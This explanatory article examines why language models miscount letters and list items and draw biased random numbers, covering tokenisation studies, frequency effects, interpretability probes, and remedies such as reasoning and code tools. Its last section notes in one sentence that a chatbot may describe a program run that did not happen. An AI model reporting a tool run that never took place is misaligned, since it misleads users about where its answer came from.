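*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* changed exactly that. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini random strings made up of two letters, such as a and b, and asked how often one of them occurred. Some strings were unbroken, so the tokeniser grouped the letters. Others had quotation marks and commas around each letter, which gave every letter its own token. Each format had 1,000 strings per range of lengths. These are the shares of correct answers for the letter a:

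| Format | 10–20 letters, direct answer | 10–20 letters, written reasoning | 30–40 letters, direct answer | 30–40 letters, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken string | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Each letter separate | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

In the longer strings, separating the letters made almost no difference when the model answered directly, and written reasoning did not help when the letters were grouped. Doing both raised accuracy from 6.4% to 56.1%. Grouped letters and the lack of a running tally are therefore separate obstacles.

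*LLM The Genius Paradox* (Xu and Ma, 2024) used real words and reached the opposite conclusion, that tokenisation does not explain the counting errors. Xu and Ma asked models how often a letter occurred in each of 500 English words, and GPT-4o was right 82% of the time. They then altered the words, for example by shuffling the letters or putting dashes between them, and for some models they overrode the tokeniser so that each letter was its own token. None of these changes helped consistently, and some made the results worse.

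Uzan and Pinter object that dashes and other added characters make the input longer, noisier and less like the text the models were trained on. Overriding the tokeniser avoids the added characters but still gives a model its input in an unfamiliar form.

Models can read text split into single characters surprisingly well. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave models school-level maths problems with one token per character. Qwen3-32B solved 93.0% of them, down from 95.6% in the normal form, but the smallest Qwen3 model fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

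But a model that can read separate letters does not necessarily reason about them. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on multiple-choice questions split into single characters. The models turned the letters back into familiar word tokens and worked with those. The researchers could recover between 51% and 97% of the usual word tokens from the models' internal states at the best layer. When they removed the traces of these words from the early layers, the models answered many more questions wrongly.

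This weakens Xu and Ma's refutation. A model trained on ordinary tokens may recombine the letters before it counts them, so its failure does not show how a model trained on letters would do. Their other results also fit a two-part explanation. The changes to the words did not help when the models answered directly, but GPT-4o solved all of Xu and Ma's counting tasks once it reasoned in writing.

The counting step is also harder than the length of a word suggests. Most models can count far more than ten identical letters in a row, but Dai and Fan found that models count much less accurately when the row contains different letters, as a word does.

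### Models that receive the letters

A fairer test gives a model the spelling throughout its training. Rabe and colleagues trained pairs of small models on the same text in the same order, with the same tokeniser. In one model of each pair, they mixed a description of each token's first 16 bytes, including their positions, into the token's embedding. An unaccented English letter takes up one byte.

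They then tested the largest pair on words of 4 to 10 letters, with three examples in each prompt:

| Task | Standard model | Model with spelling added |
|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Write the word backwards | 0% | 0% |

Because the spelling was the only difference, this is good evidence that hidden letters cause some of the errors. They don't cause all of them, since the improved model still miscounted nearly three-quarters of the time. These models are tiny, with under a billion weights, and larger ones trained on more text learn much of the spelling without help, so the size of the gain doesn't carry over to a commercial chatbot.

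A byte-level model receives "strawberry" as ten separate units instead of word-piece tokens, so it doesn't have to recall the spelling, but it still has to count the letters. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier byte-level models, such as ByT5, handled character tasks more reliably than models with ordinary tokens. This fits the view that tokenisation is part of the problem.

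Character-level models remain rare mainly because of the computation they require. Rabe and colleagues note that they can match ordinary models trained on the same data, but need far more computation because every text becomes several times longer. Instead of training such a model from scratch, developers can convert an existing one to read bytes, as *Bolmo* (2025) describes.

### Newer models, words and random strings

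The models in *CharBench* date from 2023 and 2024, and none of them reasoned before answering, because the prompt allowed only a number. *SyntaxBench*, from October 2026, covers newer ones, including Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS. Larni and colleagues ran eight open models with 2 to 32 billion weights, some with reasoning mode both on and off. They did not test the largest commercial models, and they had models count all the letters in a string but not the occurrences of a particular letter.

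Half the strings were English dictionary words, many of them rare, and half were random letters of matching lengths. The difference between the two was significant in only 25 of the 197 comparisons, and in 23 of those the models did better on the random strings.

Larni and colleagues attribute this to tokenisation. In their tests, tokens averaged 3.2 letters in English but only 1.9 in random strings, so the random strings exposed more of their letters to the models. Gemma 4 31B, for example, counted 11 letters in "undeclared", which has ten and is split into the tokens "unde", "cl" and "ared".

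With reasoning off, the models gave the right length for 98% of English words that form a single token, such as "getter" and "terminal", but for only 46% of words of six or more tokens. With reasoning on, the figures were 100% and 75%.

This decline is weaker evidence about tokenisation than it seems, because words with more tokens are also longer. Larni and colleagues point out that random strings did better than English words with the same number of tokens, but length confounds that comparison too. At the average rates, six tokens hold about 19 letters of English but only 11 random letters. The comparison between strings of equal length is better evidence because it avoids this problem.

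Larger models were more accurate. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5's accuracy on length rose from 70% for the 2-billion-parameter version to 88% for the 9-billion and 96% for the 27-billion.

Reasoning mode had mixed effects. Larni and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B whether strings were palindromes, which read the same in both directions. Without examples in the prompt, reasoning raised its accuracy from 92% to 96%. With four examples, reasoning lowered it from 95% to 89%, mainly because the model missed more real palindromes. On the easier tasks, Gemma 4 31B did about equally well with and without reasoning.

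### Reversing, extracting and avoiding letters

Reversing a word requires more than recalling and counting its letters, because the model also has to keep track of its place while writing them in an unfamiliar order. The small models that Rabe and colleagues trained never managed it. They usually wrote the word forwards, giving "wheat" instead of "taehw". The added spelling made no difference, which suggests that access to the letters is not enough for this task.

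Larger models also spell text better than they manipulate it. Acharya and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, *CUTE*, in which models could spell their tokens but often failed to use the spelling to change a text. Xu and Ma found that models also had trouble recognising part of a word. When asked whether a string such as "raw" occurs in "strawberry", GPT-4o was right 87% of the time. The eight other models scored between 50% and 73%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

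*SyntaxBench* includes a task in which models compute the edit distance between two strings, which is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. For example, "cat" and "cart" have a distance of 1. With four examples, GPT-OSS-20B gave the right distance 89% of the time, while no other model exceeded 43%.

The hardest task was to copy the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The English documents averaged about 2,100 characters, so a small error in the running count would shift the whole answer. GPT-OSS-20B again did best but succeeded in only 6.75% of cases, and no other model reached 1%.

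To write without a given letter, a model has to take account of whether each token contains that letter before choosing it. Current models are good at recognizing whether a single string contains a letter. DeepSeek-R1-32B was right 99.4% of the time when asked to do this on *SyntaxBench*. But if each word in a 200-word essay had an independent 0.6% chance of containing the forbidden letter, only about 30% of such essays would be free of it. The actual share could be higher or lower, because judging a finished word is a different task from choosing the next one.

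### After "strawberry"

Public examples of miscounted letters continued after "strawberry". In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, users posted conversations in which it counted three b's in "blueberry", which has two. In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues found that leading chatbots answered the original "strawberry" question correctly but failed on slight variations. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 made mistakes, and Gemini answered incorrectly when "strawberry" had an extra r and a bracket.

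These examples show that the errors still occurred, but not how often. Rabe and colleagues chose them from a few deliberate attempts to make the chatbots fail, and people are more likely to post a strange answer than a correct one.

The original question has also become a poor test. Its answer is widely available online, and Rabe and colleagues present chatbot replies from January 2026 as evidence that developers trained recent models on it directly. A chatbot can therefore answer "three" without recalling or counting any letters. The misspelling "strawberrry" is more informative because it has four r's, so the memorised answer is wrong.

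## How a likely answer displaces the right one

A chatbot that finds three r's in "strawberrry", which has four, has given the answer that usually follows this question. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that such errors are to be expected from a system that learned by predicting text. (Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it.) On their account, a model does better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

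Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability theory. The model looks for the output that is most probable given the input, and the rule splits this probability into two factors:

P(output given input) is proportional to P(input given output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is as text in general. A coded message has only one correct decoding, so the first factor should be zero for every other sentence, and the second should have no influence. But a trained network rarely rules anything out completely, and as long as a wrong answer keeps some chance of fitting, being common makes it more likely to be chosen.

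In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a sentence saying that names "were chanted for security reasons", and it decoded "chanted" as "changed". Suppose "chanted" fits the code 9 times as well as "changed", but "changed" is 100 times as common in such a sentence. Multiplying fit by frequency then favours "changed" by 100 to 9. If "chanted" fitted 1,000 times as well, it would win by 10 to 1. Likely answers should therefore rarely displace right ones when a model can do a task precisely, and do so more often as the model becomes less sure.

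McCoy and colleagues claim only that the training task has the form of this calculation, not that models carry it out. They predict that a rare answer will be harder for models than a common one when everything else is equal, but they don't claim that models are incapable of such tasks.

### Ciphers, reversed sentences and counts

The 2023 tests covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. All five models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

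The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site. They made a less likely set by replacing some words with odd but grammatical ones of the same length, and a very unlikely set by shuffling the words of those sentences. The models then had to recover each sentence from an altered form. A program that followed the instructions would do equally well on all three sets, because the steps don't depend on what the sentence means. GPT-4's accuracy varied widely:

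| Task | Likely sentences | Very unlikely sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

The effect was smaller when GPT-4 had to form a word from the first letters of seven others. It was right 76% of the time for common words and 67% for rare ones.

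Accuracy fell more when the answer was unlikely than when the question was. The alphabet has 26 letters, so encoding a message by shifting each letter 13 places is the same operation as decoding it. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly but encoded only 21%. The difference is that decoding produces ordinary English, while encoding produces what looks like gibberish.

GPT-4 also did better on familiar tasks. It decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in online text, but fewer than 3% with any other shift. It sorted words alphabetically with 80% accuracy and in reverse alphabetical order with 32%. When it sorted numbers, where both directions are about equally common online, its accuracy was 82% in one direction and 80% in the other.

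Tokenization, which hides a word's letters from the model, can't explain much of this. Putting words in order requires no spelling, and GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words correctly in a separate test.

The models similarly favoured common answers when counting. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one example, but also answered 30 when there were 29. Accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, which are the most common numbers in text. For lists of words, GPT-4's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with how common the correct number was and 0.70 with its size. To separate these two effects, the researchers compared numbers that were much more common than their neighbours with those neighbours. Both groups had the same average size, but the models did much better on the common numbers.

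Part of that advantage may be luck. A model that defaults to 30 whenever it is uncertain will be right when the true count is 30, even if it counts no better. That still fits the argument, because 30 is a common number and matches the round numbers that Dai and Fan found among wrong answers.

Unlike those five models, OpenAI's o1 had training aimed specifically at reasoning. The group's follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), found that o1 did substantially better on many of the tests but still showed the same qualitative patterns. The group notes that o1's training probably still included next-word prediction.

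A more recent result suggests that frequency alone doesn't determine which counts a model gets wrong. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each number occurs in 50,000 documents from OLMo 2's training text and compared this with how well the model counted lists of that length. The correlation was 0.66 over lengths from 3 to 15, but −0.12 from 8 upwards, where the model made most of its mistakes. The overall correlation could arise just because small numbers are both more common and easier to count to.

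### Answering before checking

A chatbot can also commit to an answer too early because of the order in which it writes. McCoy and colleagues list the inability to change text already written as one of eleven effects of learning by prediction.

In a well-known example from 2025, users asked ChatGPT whether any team in the NFL, the American football league, has a name that doesn't end in "s", and shared its replies. All 32 names end in "s", so the answer is no. ChatGPT answered yes and named a team, then wrote that the team's name did end in "s" and named another, sometimes over and over.

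The model writes "yes" before it has written any of the names. In principle it could check all 32 internally first, but if that check is unreliable, the first word depends largely on what usually follows such a question. That is often "yes", because people often ask about an exception when there is one. There was one for two seasons, when Washington's team played as the Washington Football Team.

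Once the reply contains "yes", the most likely continuation is an example. Checking one name already in the text is easier than checking the whole league, so the model can then reject a wrong example. But it can't delete the "yes", which makes another example likely.

The replies fit this explanation, but they also fit others, such as a tendency to accept whatever a question implies. Counting tests provide controlled evidence that the order matters. Ait Hou and colleagues gave three models lists of 10 to 15 common words and had them write out the items before giving the total. Accuracy was between 97% and 100%. When the models gave the total at once, on lists of the same lengths, Qwen 2.5 32B was right about 48% of the time, Gemma 2 27B 16% and OLMo 2 32B never. Writing out the items also gives the model a fresh copy to work from, so the improvement may not come from the order alone.

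### Three ways to look inside a model

A model may give a wrong answer because it never computed the right one, or because it did and then wrote something else. The reply looks the same in both cases, so researchers examine the vectors that pass through the model's layers. After attention, each layer applies a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately and adds the result to that vector.

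Linear probes, which Dai and Fan also used, multiply the numbers in a vector by fitted weights and add the results to estimate the count. A good estimate doesn't prove that the model uses the count, or even that it has counted. The items are all in the prompt, so a probe can estimate the count from a vector that preserves enough of the prompt.

The logit lens shows how an answer develops. It takes the vector from a middle layer and passes it directly to the model's final step, which turns a vector into logits. The highest logit shows which token would rank first if the model stopped at that layer. The lens can miss information that a middle layer holds in a form the final step can't decode.

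These two methods only observe the model, while activation patching changes it. Researchers run the model on a prompt such as "The number of a's in apple is" and save its vectors. They then run it on an altered prompt, for example one that asks about p's, and replace one vector with its saved counterpart. If the output moves back towards the answer for a's, the part they replaced matters for the task. They measure this as

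restored share = (patched lead − altered lead) / (original lead − altered lead)

where "lead" is how far the logit of the original prompt's right answer is ahead of its rivals. Suppose the lead is 2 on the original prompt, −1 on the altered one and 0.5 after the replacement. The restored share is 1.5/3, or 50%. A negative share means that the replaced part works against the right answer.

All three methods require access to a model's internal numbers, so outside researchers can apply them only to models with public weights. The studies below used models with 0.4 to 72 billion weights, most of them under 15 billion. None of the studies used a leading commercial chatbot.

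### Letter counts that fade before the answer

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* applied all three methods to letter counting in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights. The correct answer to each of its 10,000 questions was 1, 2 or 3, each equally often, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The base models scored close to that, and most post-trained ones reached only about 40%.

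The Qwen and Gemma base models mostly answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers. On this test, always answering "1" is no better than guessing.

The probes did much better than the models. In Qwen2.5 3B, probes on a single token predicted how often a letter occurred in it with over 90% accuracy in the early layers, even for tokens that were not in their training data. Probes for the whole word's count were over 80% accurate at the word's last token, but stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. Some of the information is therefore lost between the word and the answer.

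The logit lens also showed that, in questions the models got wrong, the wrong answer pulled further ahead of the right one in the last layers. The final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30% in Qwen2.5 3B and 7% in Llama 3.2 3B, although this varied widely between questions. The researchers call the parts responsible "negative circuits" because they reduce the probability of the correct count.

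Using activation patching, the researchers found no single part of the attention mechanism that carries the count to the answer. The information was spread across many parts, each with a small effect. One part of Qwen's last layer had a negative restored share of 10 to 15%, which is consistent with suppression. However, the researchers patched only prompts on which the model already favoured the right answer, so this is indirect evidence about its mistakes.

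The study's larger models had the same problem, and the researchers conclude that scale doesn't solve it. But the largest had only 9 billion weights, which is too small to support that conclusion for today's leading chatbots.

### A fixed answer for repeated words

Venkatesh traced some errors in counting repeated words to individual feed-forward blocks. Given "apple" ten times, separated only by spaces, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. Two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

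In Llama 3.2 1B, the logit lens shows the leading number changing from 12 to 8 at the feed-forward block of layer 14. The block does the same for lists of any length from 8 to 15, so its output doesn't depend on the count. In all three models that failed, the block that settles the wrong answer lies 85 to 93% of the way through the network.

To test whether these blocks cause the errors, Venkatesh disabled them. Without its block, Llama 3.2 1B still answered 8 for ten words, but its answer for twelve or fifteen words changed from 8 to 16. In Llama 3.2 3B, Venkatesh replaced the block's output with its average on lists of different words. The model then answered 11 for ten or eleven words and 13 for twelve. The blocks influence the answer, but neither model counted reliably without them.

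Small changes to the prompt could matter just as much. Llama 3.2 3B counted ten words correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated them, or when the request began with "how many". Llama 3.2 1B failed with every word or letter tested but counted ten 1s or ten 0s correctly. The two larger Qwen models counted ten apples correctly but miscounted the apples when "banana" replaced one of them. Venkatesh examined the models' internal processing on a single prompt for each condition, so it isn't clear how general these patterns are.

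### Stored in the wrong direction

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) offers a geometric explanation of how a model can store a count that a probe can read, yet fail to write it. In the final step, the model multiplies the vector with each token's learned list of numbers to get that token's logit. Suppose the vector has only two numbers, and the second is the count. If the learned list for the token "7" is (5, 0), its logit is five times the first number, whatever the count is. A probe with the weights (0, 1) would still read the count perfectly.

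The cosine of the angle between the probe's weights and a token's list measures how well they line up. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In Qwen3 8B, it averaged 0.016 for counts and number tokens, compared with 0.013 for random directions. On a multiple-choice knowledge test that the model does well on, the figures for the answer letters were between 0.31 and 0.48.

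Garcia then tried two repairs on questions that ask how many things of one kind a passage mentions. One changed only the learned lists of numbers for the digits 1 to 9. The other retrained part of the attention mechanism, which involved about 200 times as many numbers.

| Change to Qwen3 8B | Only the digits 1 to 9 allowed | Free writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| New lists for the nine digits | 60.7% | 0% |
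| Retrained attention | 96.0% | 83.1% |

The 83.1% comes from a version that also learned letter counting and addition. Versions trained only on this kind of question scored between 94.5% and 97%.

New digit lists helped only when the model had to choose a digit. In free writing, it is less likely to produce digits than more common tokens such as spaces and line breaks. The unchanged model's low scores are therefore harder to interpret, because a reply that doesn't start with a digit isn't necessarily a miscount.

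Garcia's results show that the angle can't be the whole explanation. On more natural counting questions, Qwen3 8B chose the right digit 88.7% of the time, although the cosine was just as low, at 0.015. Later layers can presumably move a count from the direction where earlier layers store it to one that the final step uses. In another test, retraining only the feed-forward blocks raised accuracy in free writing to 96%, yet the correct digit still ranked 3,384th in the vocabulary under the logit lens.

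### Seven models, the same lists

Ait Hou and colleagues asked whether different models fail in the same way. They gave seven models, with 14 to 72 billion weights, the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items, made up of common words, rare words, foreign words or random strings. If the failures came from a general limit, such as attention that gets too thin over a long list, all models should get steadily worse as the lists grow. Qwen 2.5 32B did nothing of the kind. These are its results for common words, along with those of a probe that read its last layer:

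| Items in the list | Model correct | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 93% |
| 11 | 5% | 85% |
| 12 | 75% | 75% |
| 13 | 25% | 85% |
| 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 93% |

The model tended to replace an odd number with an even one next to it, such as 12 for 11. Each score is based on only 20 lists, but the gap between even and odd lengths appeared across all five kinds of list. Gemma 2 27B made the same kind of error. Llama 3.1 70B nearly always answered too low, and OLMo 2 32B favoured a few mid-sized numbers. The patterns differed enough that the model behind a set of 40 wrong answers could be identified 93% of the time.

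All seven models counted random strings more accurately than common words, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens, so long or awkward tokens did not cause the errors.

The researchers also fitted probes for all seven models on 520 lists of common words. On lists that a model got wrong, its probe recovered the true count 85 to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Probes fitted to shuffled counts were right about 7% of the time. The logit lens showed the mistake arising late in the network, as it had for letters and repeated words. When Qwen and Gemma miscounted odd-length lists, their middle layers favoured the correct final digit, and their last layers switched to the wrong one.

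Together, these studies are good evidence that some counting failures happen when the model turns stored information into output, but weaker evidence that the model has counted. A list of eleven common words takes eleven tokens in Qwen, so a probe might get the count from the model's information about position. A probe fitted on lists of up to ten items also estimated about 10 for every length from 11 to 15, so it was not reading a general running total.

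The bias towards even numbers begins before post-training. On common words, the base version of Qwen 2.5 32B was 47 percentage points more accurate on lists of 10, 12 or 14 items than on lists of 11, 13 or 15. Post-training widened the gap to 77 points. Across all the lists, a version of the model trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek's R1 had almost the same gap as the standard chatbot, even though it reasoned before answering.

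Ait Hou and colleagues tested whether a repair for one model would also work on another with the same symptom. They reversed and halved the output of one late feed-forward block. This corrected about 20% of the odd-length failures in Qwen 2.5 32B and 25% in the 14B version, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B. In a first trial on eight of Gemma's failures, the repair had seemed to work about 69% of the time. Even in Qwen 2.5 32B, it fixed 84 answers but spoiled 182.

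## What reasoning, code and checking can repair

Researchers who altered single blocks inside a model corrected some miscounts but caused others. Chatbot users cannot change the model's internals, but they can have it reason in writing, give it random numbers from an outside source, let it run a program, or check its answer. Each remedy fixes only some failures.

### Writing the steps down

A model that answers the strawberry question at once has to recall the spelling and count the r's before it writes anything. Written reasoning spreads this work over many tokens:

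| Letter | s | t | r | a | w | b | e | r | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r's so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Each letter now has its own token, so the model no longer has to work out how many r's "berry" contains. At each step it needs only the current letter and the previous total, and at the end it copies the last total as its answer. The model still spells the word from memory, though, so a misspelling can lead to a wrong total.

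In April 2025, Xu and Ma reported at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, that written reasoning was the most reliable aid for questions about the letters in a word. They asked nine models how often a letter occurs in a word, whether the word contains a given string, how long it is, and how many different letters it has. They then tried four ways of reasoning. The simplest was to work step by step, while another, self-consistency, has the model reason five times and takes the most common answer. All four improved accuracy on every question, and GPT-4o's scores rose from between 82% and 92% to nearly 100%. Self-consistency gave the steadiest gains across models, but more than five attempts brought no clear further benefit.

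In one example, Llama 3 answered directly that "confusable" has two a's. When it reasoned first, it wrote out c-o-n-f-u-s-a-b-l-e and found one.

The other remedies that Xu and Ma tried were less dependable. Training Llama 3 on 10,000 letter-counting examples raised its score on that task from 35% to 70% but lowered its score for counting the distinct letters in a word from 58% to 35%. Putting worked examples in the prompt helped the open models count occurrences of a letter but made most models worse at counting distinct letters. Rewording the question had unpredictable effects. Llama 3's accuracy ranged from 22% to 55% across six versions of the letter question, and the lowest score came from a prompt that Claude had rewritten to improve it.

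The words in this study had nine letters on average, and the letter to be counted usually occurred only once, so the results don't show how high a model can count. For long rows of identical items, reasoning made almost no difference.

Reasoning can also help a model pick out everything that fits a rule. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* gave models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and compared how well they judged each word separately with how well they listed all the words that fit. It used the F1 score, which falls below 1 if a model misses a fitting word or includes a wrong one. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower on listing than on judging, but with reasoning it scored only 0.01 lower.

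### Why reasoning adds no randomness

A correct calculation gives the same result every time it starts from the same numbers, so reasoning helps with counting but not with producing random results. A chatbot that reasons before simulating a coin flip does sample more tokens, but nothing ensures that half of its answers will be "heads".

In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had models flip coins with different probabilities after writing up to 500 words of analysis. Longer reasoning made Llama 3.1 slightly more accurate. It did not consistently improve the GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5 models they tested, and sometimes increased their bias.

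Turning reasoning off doesn't solve the problem either. When Gu and colleagues turned it off in Qwen3-8B and asked the model for a random number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 every time.

### Supplying the random number

If a model can calculate but cannot make a fair random draw, the randomness can come from outside the model. Gu and colleagues tested this by putting a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asking the model to convert it into the required choice.

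In one example, Qwen3-32B received a number beginning 0.6394 and a list of seven colours: red, green, blue, yellow, purple, pink and black. It multiplied the number by 7, which gives about 4.48, and rounded down to 4. Purple is at position 4 when the list is numbered from 0. Each colour covers one seventh of the range from 0 to 1, so all seven are equally likely if the number supplied is drawn uniformly from that range.

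The method worked for models above a certain size. When choosing among ten digits, Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more weights passed a statistical test of fairness, while the two smaller ones failed. Sampling from a bell curve requires a harder formula, and the 4-billion-weight model failed at that along with the two smaller ones. The larger models also handled unequal probabilities and a mixture of two bell curves.

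Shuffling fifty items takes more than one such number. A 16-digit number has only 10^16 possible values, far fewer than the possible orders of fifty items, so most orders could never come up. A user could instead assign a random number to each item and have the model sort the items by number, but software that can produce those fifty numbers can also shuffle the list.

### Simulating a generator by hand

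Ordinary software usually gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, a fixed calculation that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. Real generators work with far larger numbers, but a toy version could multiply the current number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after division by 16. From a seed of 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11 and so on.

Gu and colleagues gave models the code of a generator and a seed, and had them work through it in writing without running it. For digits from 0 to 9, this is how often the model's result matched the program's:

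| Model | Correct results |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% |

The models failed on a generator for a bell curve, which needs two random numbers in a row. By the second, the generator's internal number had become very large, and the models made mistakes multiplying it by another large number.

Even when a model does the arithmetic correctly, the generator still needs a seed. When the researchers let the models choose it, the models favoured certain seeds, and the bias returned. A generator also has to remember its current number from one draw to the next, but a chatbot does not carry that number over between separate calls. And writing out a long calculation for every draw takes so much computation that Gu and colleagues consider it impractical for an AI agent that needs many random choices. They suggest giving the model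 a sampling tool that keeps track of its own state.

### Letting the model accept or reject

A third method splits the work between software and model. Xiao and colleagues adapted rejection sampling, a standard technique for turning draws from an easy distribution into draws from a harder one. Software proposes a result x, which comes up with probability Q(x), and the model should keep it with probability

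A(x) = P(x) / (M × Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability the user wants, and M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). If the model rejects the proposal, software makes another.

Suppose the user wants heads 70% of the time and the software flips a fair coin. M is then 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The model should keep every flip that lands heads, and keep tails with probability 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5), or about 43%. Out of 100 flips, it keeps about 50 heads and 21 tails, so about 70% of the kept flips are heads.

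The model still has to decide at random whether to keep tails, which it does badly, but the error has less effect on the result. If it keeps tails 60% of the time instead of 43%, a 17-point error, the final share of heads is 62.5%, only 7.5 points below the 70% target. The method fails if the model never keeps tails, because it will then return heads every time.

Xiao and colleagues tested four models on 101 coins, with probabilities of heads from 0 to 1, and collected 100 flips of each. When Llama 3.1 70B flipped the coins itself, its share of heads differed from the correct probability by about 20 percentage points on average. With rejection sampling, the difference fell to 6 points. A perfect coin would be about 3 points off in 100 flips by chance. Rejection sampling also improved the other three models' results.

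The improvement is only partly explained. Llama's average error was still only 12 points when the proposal was always the same and so added no outside randomness, which suggests that the new wording of the task also helped. The model often miscalculated the acceptance probability, but telling it to use the right formula raised the error from 6 to 7 points. The method has little practical use for coins, since software that can flip a fair coin can flip a 70/30 coin just as easily.

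### Training for fairer draws

Developers can also train a model to give better probabilities. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 models of 0.6 to 27 billion weights. Each training request was for one random number from a named distribution.

Two kinds of training each cut the model's typical error by a factor of two to four, including on 12 kinds of distribution that were not in the training data. In the first, the model learned the correct probability of every possible next token. In the second, which took about ten times as many training steps, it learned from example answers sampled by ordinary software.

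The effect partly carried over to requests without stated probabilities, such as naming a random city or animal. Before training, Gemma 3 27B gave a different answer in only 6% of its replies, and the first kind of training raised this to 40%. Eight of the 12 models came to give significantly more varied answers, but the two Llama models and the smallest Qwen came to give less varied ones.

After the training, most of the models scored lower on a set of general tests, with the largest drop in school-level arithmetic. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on very short answers discouraged the models from reasoning at length. They also point out that a random number generator is exact and takes less computation when someone can write the distribution down. Training is more useful for requests like "name a random city", where a person would otherwise have to list all the valid answers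 first.

### Handing the job to a program

For a shuffled list, one line of Python is enough:

```python
import random; print(random.sample(range(1, 51), 50))
```

In Python, `range(1, 51)` means the numbers from 1 to 50, because the range excludes its upper limit. The `sample` function picks fifty of them without repeats, so the list contains each number exactly once, whatever random numbers the computer produces. How random the order is depends on the generator and its seed. If someone could profit from predicting the order, as in a prize draw, `random.SystemRandom().sample(range(1, 51), 50)` is safer because it takes its randomness from the operating system.

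Counting letters is just as short. `"strawberry".count("r")` returns 3, and tokens play no part in it.

Models are good at writing such programs even when they cannot do the task themselves. Xu and Ma found that models specialised in code answered counting questions badly in words but solved them when asked for a Python program. In the 15-word test from *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Qwen2.5 models scored 0.26 to 0.48 when they listed the words that fit a rule, 0.60 to 0.77 when they judged the words one by one, and about 0.99 when they wrote the rule as code.

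The prompt stated these simple rules outright. In the same study, models also wrote tests to check whether a program does what its description says, which required them to work out the correct results from prose. The tests by Qwen2.5 models accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs. A closer look at one model found that 70% of its sets of tests ran properly but had the wrong expected results.

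Small coding mistakes can also spoil a shuffle. If the program uses `choices` instead of `sample`, it puts each number back after drawing it, so repeats and omissions are almost certain. A program that shuffles `range(1, 50)` leaves out the number 50. These mistakes do not necessarily produce an error message.

Code that calls a random number generator correctly can still return the same numbers on every run. This happened when Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run Python, probably because the closed environment that ran the code seemed to start from the same seed each time. Telling the models to seed the generator with the current time solved the problem for Gemini 3.0 Pro. Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction, and calls made at almost the same moment could still produce related numbers.

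If the chatbot then writes out the program's list again token by token, it can drop or repeat an entry, although Dai and Fan's copying test suggests this is unlikely with only fifty numbers. A product that displays the program's output directly avoids this risk.

### When a chatbot uses its tools

None of this helps if the chatbot never runs the program, and it may even describe a run that did not happen. Whether it runs the program can depend on a single word in the request. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (October 2026) gave Qwen3-8B programming tasks and changed only the verb. It reports that "write" often led to a tool call, while "discuss" could lead to an ordinary text answer. The verb also mattered in Irregular's password requests.

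More capable models do not necessarily use tools more often. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes an experiment in which weaker models such as GPT-3.5 ran code more readily on mathematical problems and got more of them right as a result.

A model's confidence can also keep it from using a tool. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares models that have no tool, must use one, or can choose whether to use one. When the model can choose, the prompt includes an instruction not to call a tool if it already knows the answer. That instruction is reasonable for a question about a capital city, but a model that is confident in a wrong count of the r's in a word would skip the tool and give the wrong count.

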